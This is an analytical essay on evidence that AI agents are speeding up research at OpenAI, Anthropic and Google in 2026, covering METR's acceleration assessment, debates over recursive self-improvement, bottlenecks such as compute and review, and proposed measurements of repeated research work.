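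In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in its research organisation, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, they had worked less in total than the people did. The median researcher's daily use of computation, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, rose from about $150 in early July to more than $600 in mid-August, when the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. Willison guesses that the median jumped when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

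Agent workdays are an input to research and a poor guide to results. An agent that repeats the same failed request for eight hours adds a full day to the total. The number of experiments is closer to an output. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI also had far more chips by then, and it doesn't say how many of the experiments tested something new.

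Some of the clearest savings come from using AI to redo solved work in a new form. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from four suppliers, and each kind needs its own software. In a video for investors, transcribed by Willison, the company explains that adding a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. In 2026, Mythos got Claude running on chips from AMD in three days, with almost no human help. Google finished a complex code migration six times as fast as it could have a year earlier. The companies chose these examples, so the results are probably better than average. Both jobs also had a working version to compare the new one with, which research often lacks. This lets an AI check its own progress, so the effort needed for this kind of repeated work may fall faster than the effort needed for research as a whole.

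### How good AI is at research

OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and reports that it has done so. The term means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But from January to July, humans had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of the agents' output.

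Anthropic gave agents the more open problem of how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. It scored methods by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computation. The agents designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The agents' method then did not transfer cleanly to larger models of the size that Anthropic sells.

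Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a research project, using 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher took an unproductive detour. The models saw only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had chosen the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%. But these were all human mistakes, and at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A team that always followed the model would therefore avoid some detours but also abandon some good ideas.

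### How fast the models are improving

The most direct investigation of whether AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used internal evidence from the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for more than half of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further.

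According to O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, Anthropic's staff informally reported that its internal tools made them twelve times as productive. Researchers could be twelve times as productive while research as a whole goes only twice as fast. Suppose 55% of the work goes twelve times as fast and the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. The whole process then takes 0.55/12 + 0.45, or about half the original time. O'Shei argues that this is why faster programming shifts the pressure to hardware and checking.

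People outside Anthropic can't properly check METR's conclusions, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also writes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate that AI caused most of the speedup matters most for self-improvement and is the hardest to verify.

Under Anthropic's safety policy, acceleration is "dramatic" if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than more chips or other inputs. The company told investors in late 2026 that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026) argues from METR's report, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic has already met it. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence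 within a year.

A pace that has doubled once may double again or stay at its new level. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that for progress to keep speeding up without more outside inputs, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research about 15% more productive. A single doubling of the pace doesn't establish that it does.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), by contrast, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's own AI research and development. It also finds that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

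A few weeks later, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu seemed to contradict this. In a 29 November interview, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He was using the term broadly, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

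Both statements could be true. Suppose each year's progress takes 40% more research than the last, and AI lets the same people do 40% more. The pace stays the same, but without AI it would have fallen to about 71% (1/1.4) of its earlier level. AI would then be a major factor in the progress without having accelerated it. The situation may also have changed between the October report and the interview. But an executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measurement. More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster improvement either, because a company can release the same amount of progress in smaller steps.

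### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert accepts that models are improving themselves but expects friction to stop the process from taking off. He calls this lossy self-improvement and describes three sources of loss in Interconnects.

Lambert argues that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's average error in predicting text, while a good model has to do many things well. Lower error doesn't always make a model more useful. He thinks more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. The best researchers get many ideas to work together, which he considers a very different skill from optimising one measure. He remembers similar excitement about automated machine learning during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, but it never changed his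 job.

Extra agents also soon run out of useful things to do. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem. Some can make use of 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 or 400 tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to reach a similar limit. Similar models also tend to have the same ideas, which makes the problem worse.

The last is that people control the budget. An agent may be free to run small experiments, but a company is unlikely to let it use billions of dollars' worth of computing power without supervision. Lambert thinks this slows progress only slightly, though it makes a runaway process less likely.

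The agents that trained other models almost never changed their method, which supports his view of research skill. METR's assessment is the best evidence against his forecast. Before it appeared, he wrote that he saw no fundamental change in 2026 that would make progress take off. If METR is right, the pace of progress at Anthropic has since doubled, mostly because of AI, with no sign yet of strongly diminishing returns.

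The frictions could also be temporary. A reader of Interconnects asked whether they are fixed or "just today's bottleneck", and code review at Anthropic shows why it is hard to tell. When Claude began writing most of the code, review became the new bottleneck because people could not keep up. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website, so AI has removed only part of the new bottleneck.

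Lambert may still be right that progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. METR's finding is consistent with two straight lines, the second twice as steep as the first, but a second doubling of the pace would be much harder to reconcile with his view. Each equal step on Epoch's index takes a larger increase in computing power or efficiency than the last, so even a straight line requires exponential growth in one of them. Progress that is linear on this index could still change the world quickly.

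### Chips, staff and AI all growing at once

AI companies have been adding chips and researchers while their models improve, so it is hard to tell how much each has contributed to faster progress. Suppose that over a year a company's pace of progress doubles while its supply of chips triples. If the extra chips alone would have raised the pace by 20%, everything else accounts for a factor of 2/1.2, or 1.67. If they would have raised it by 80%, everything else accounts for a factor of only 1.11. No company can rerun the year without the extra chips to find out which is correct. The causes also interact, because AI agents need chips to run on and better agents make better use of them.

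Companies adapt to sudden restrictions on their models, so these restrictions make poor natural experiments. In August 2026, OpenAI limited its Astra model to higher-security research environments because of evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%. Researchers shifted chips to other models, which made up for about 85% of the decline, so total use hardly changed. This suggests that they had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips, but we can learn little from it about how much Astra had been speeding up research.

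Better data might not end the disagreement either. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop for AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that most participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off much earlier. Each side could explain away almost any result. For example, models at the time had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected a plateau saw this as a sign of limited intelligence, while the others saw it as a software problem and expected models to catch up as soon as someone fixed it.

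Automation is just as ambiguous, because the early figures on code and time saved would look much the same in three different cases. AI may be taking over more and more research tasks and may soon take over the rest. Or it may be taking over the tasks that are easy to describe and check, in which case rapid progress only brings it sooner to the ones it can't do. Toner and colleagues also consider an "expanding pie", in which AI automates one kind of work after another but progress keeps creating new kinds that only people can do. Research could then be very fast and still need people at its centre.

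I would be wrong to conclude that measurement is useless.

Toner and colleagues still recommend collecting far more data, such as how often people have to intervene, how companies divide their computing power between experiments designed by people and by AI, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. They found that outsiders relied almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures, and that companies may choose what to share partly to attract investment. The disclosure laws in force at the time did little to change this.

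### Measuring repeated work

The CSET list has no entry for repeated work, although several of its indicators could be adapted. The most useful single figure would be the share of research computation that goes into redoing earlier work, measured in the same way for several generations of models so that any growth in the share would be visible. A few other measurements would help to show where the growth comes from:

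| Measurement | Sign that repeated work is a growing drag | Closest published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents' computation that repeats earlier work | Rises with each model | OpenAI's breakdown of agent output by kind of research task |
| Computation and time spent on checks before a new model can do research | Grow faster than the company's total resources | Dates and lengths of some pauses |
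| Number of different ideas per thousand experiments | Falls as the company adds agents | OpenAI's trend in experiments per researcher |
| Work that successive models need for an equally valuable improvement | Rises with each model | Anthropic's speed test, which always starts from the same code |
| Share of a training run that passes before the new model matches the old one | Rises with each model | None |

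No company is known to publish any of the measurements in the first column. OpenAI comes closest to publishing the first measurement, because it already sorts its agents' output into categories such as writing code, monitoring training runs and analysing results. It could also sort a sample of that output into new work, checks after a change, deliberate second attempts and accidental repetition.

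Counting exact repetitions is easy, as *DeLoop* showed for small agents. Recognising that two differently worded experiments test the same idea takes judgement, and an idea that seems new may come from the model's training data. The "shadow evaluations" of 2026 avoid the second problem by having agents work on the research question behind an unpublished paper, whose authors then grade the attempts. The agents can't recall the answer because it isn't public, and the authors know which approaches they tried and abandoned. A company could run the same test on its own unpublished research and record how often agents rediscover a known dead end.

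Companies also repeat each other's work. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Its competitors may therefore have to spend computing power finding the same improvements again. No company can measure this repetition alone, but an outside evaluator with access to several companies could estimate how much of their research overlaps, even if it could publish only the total.
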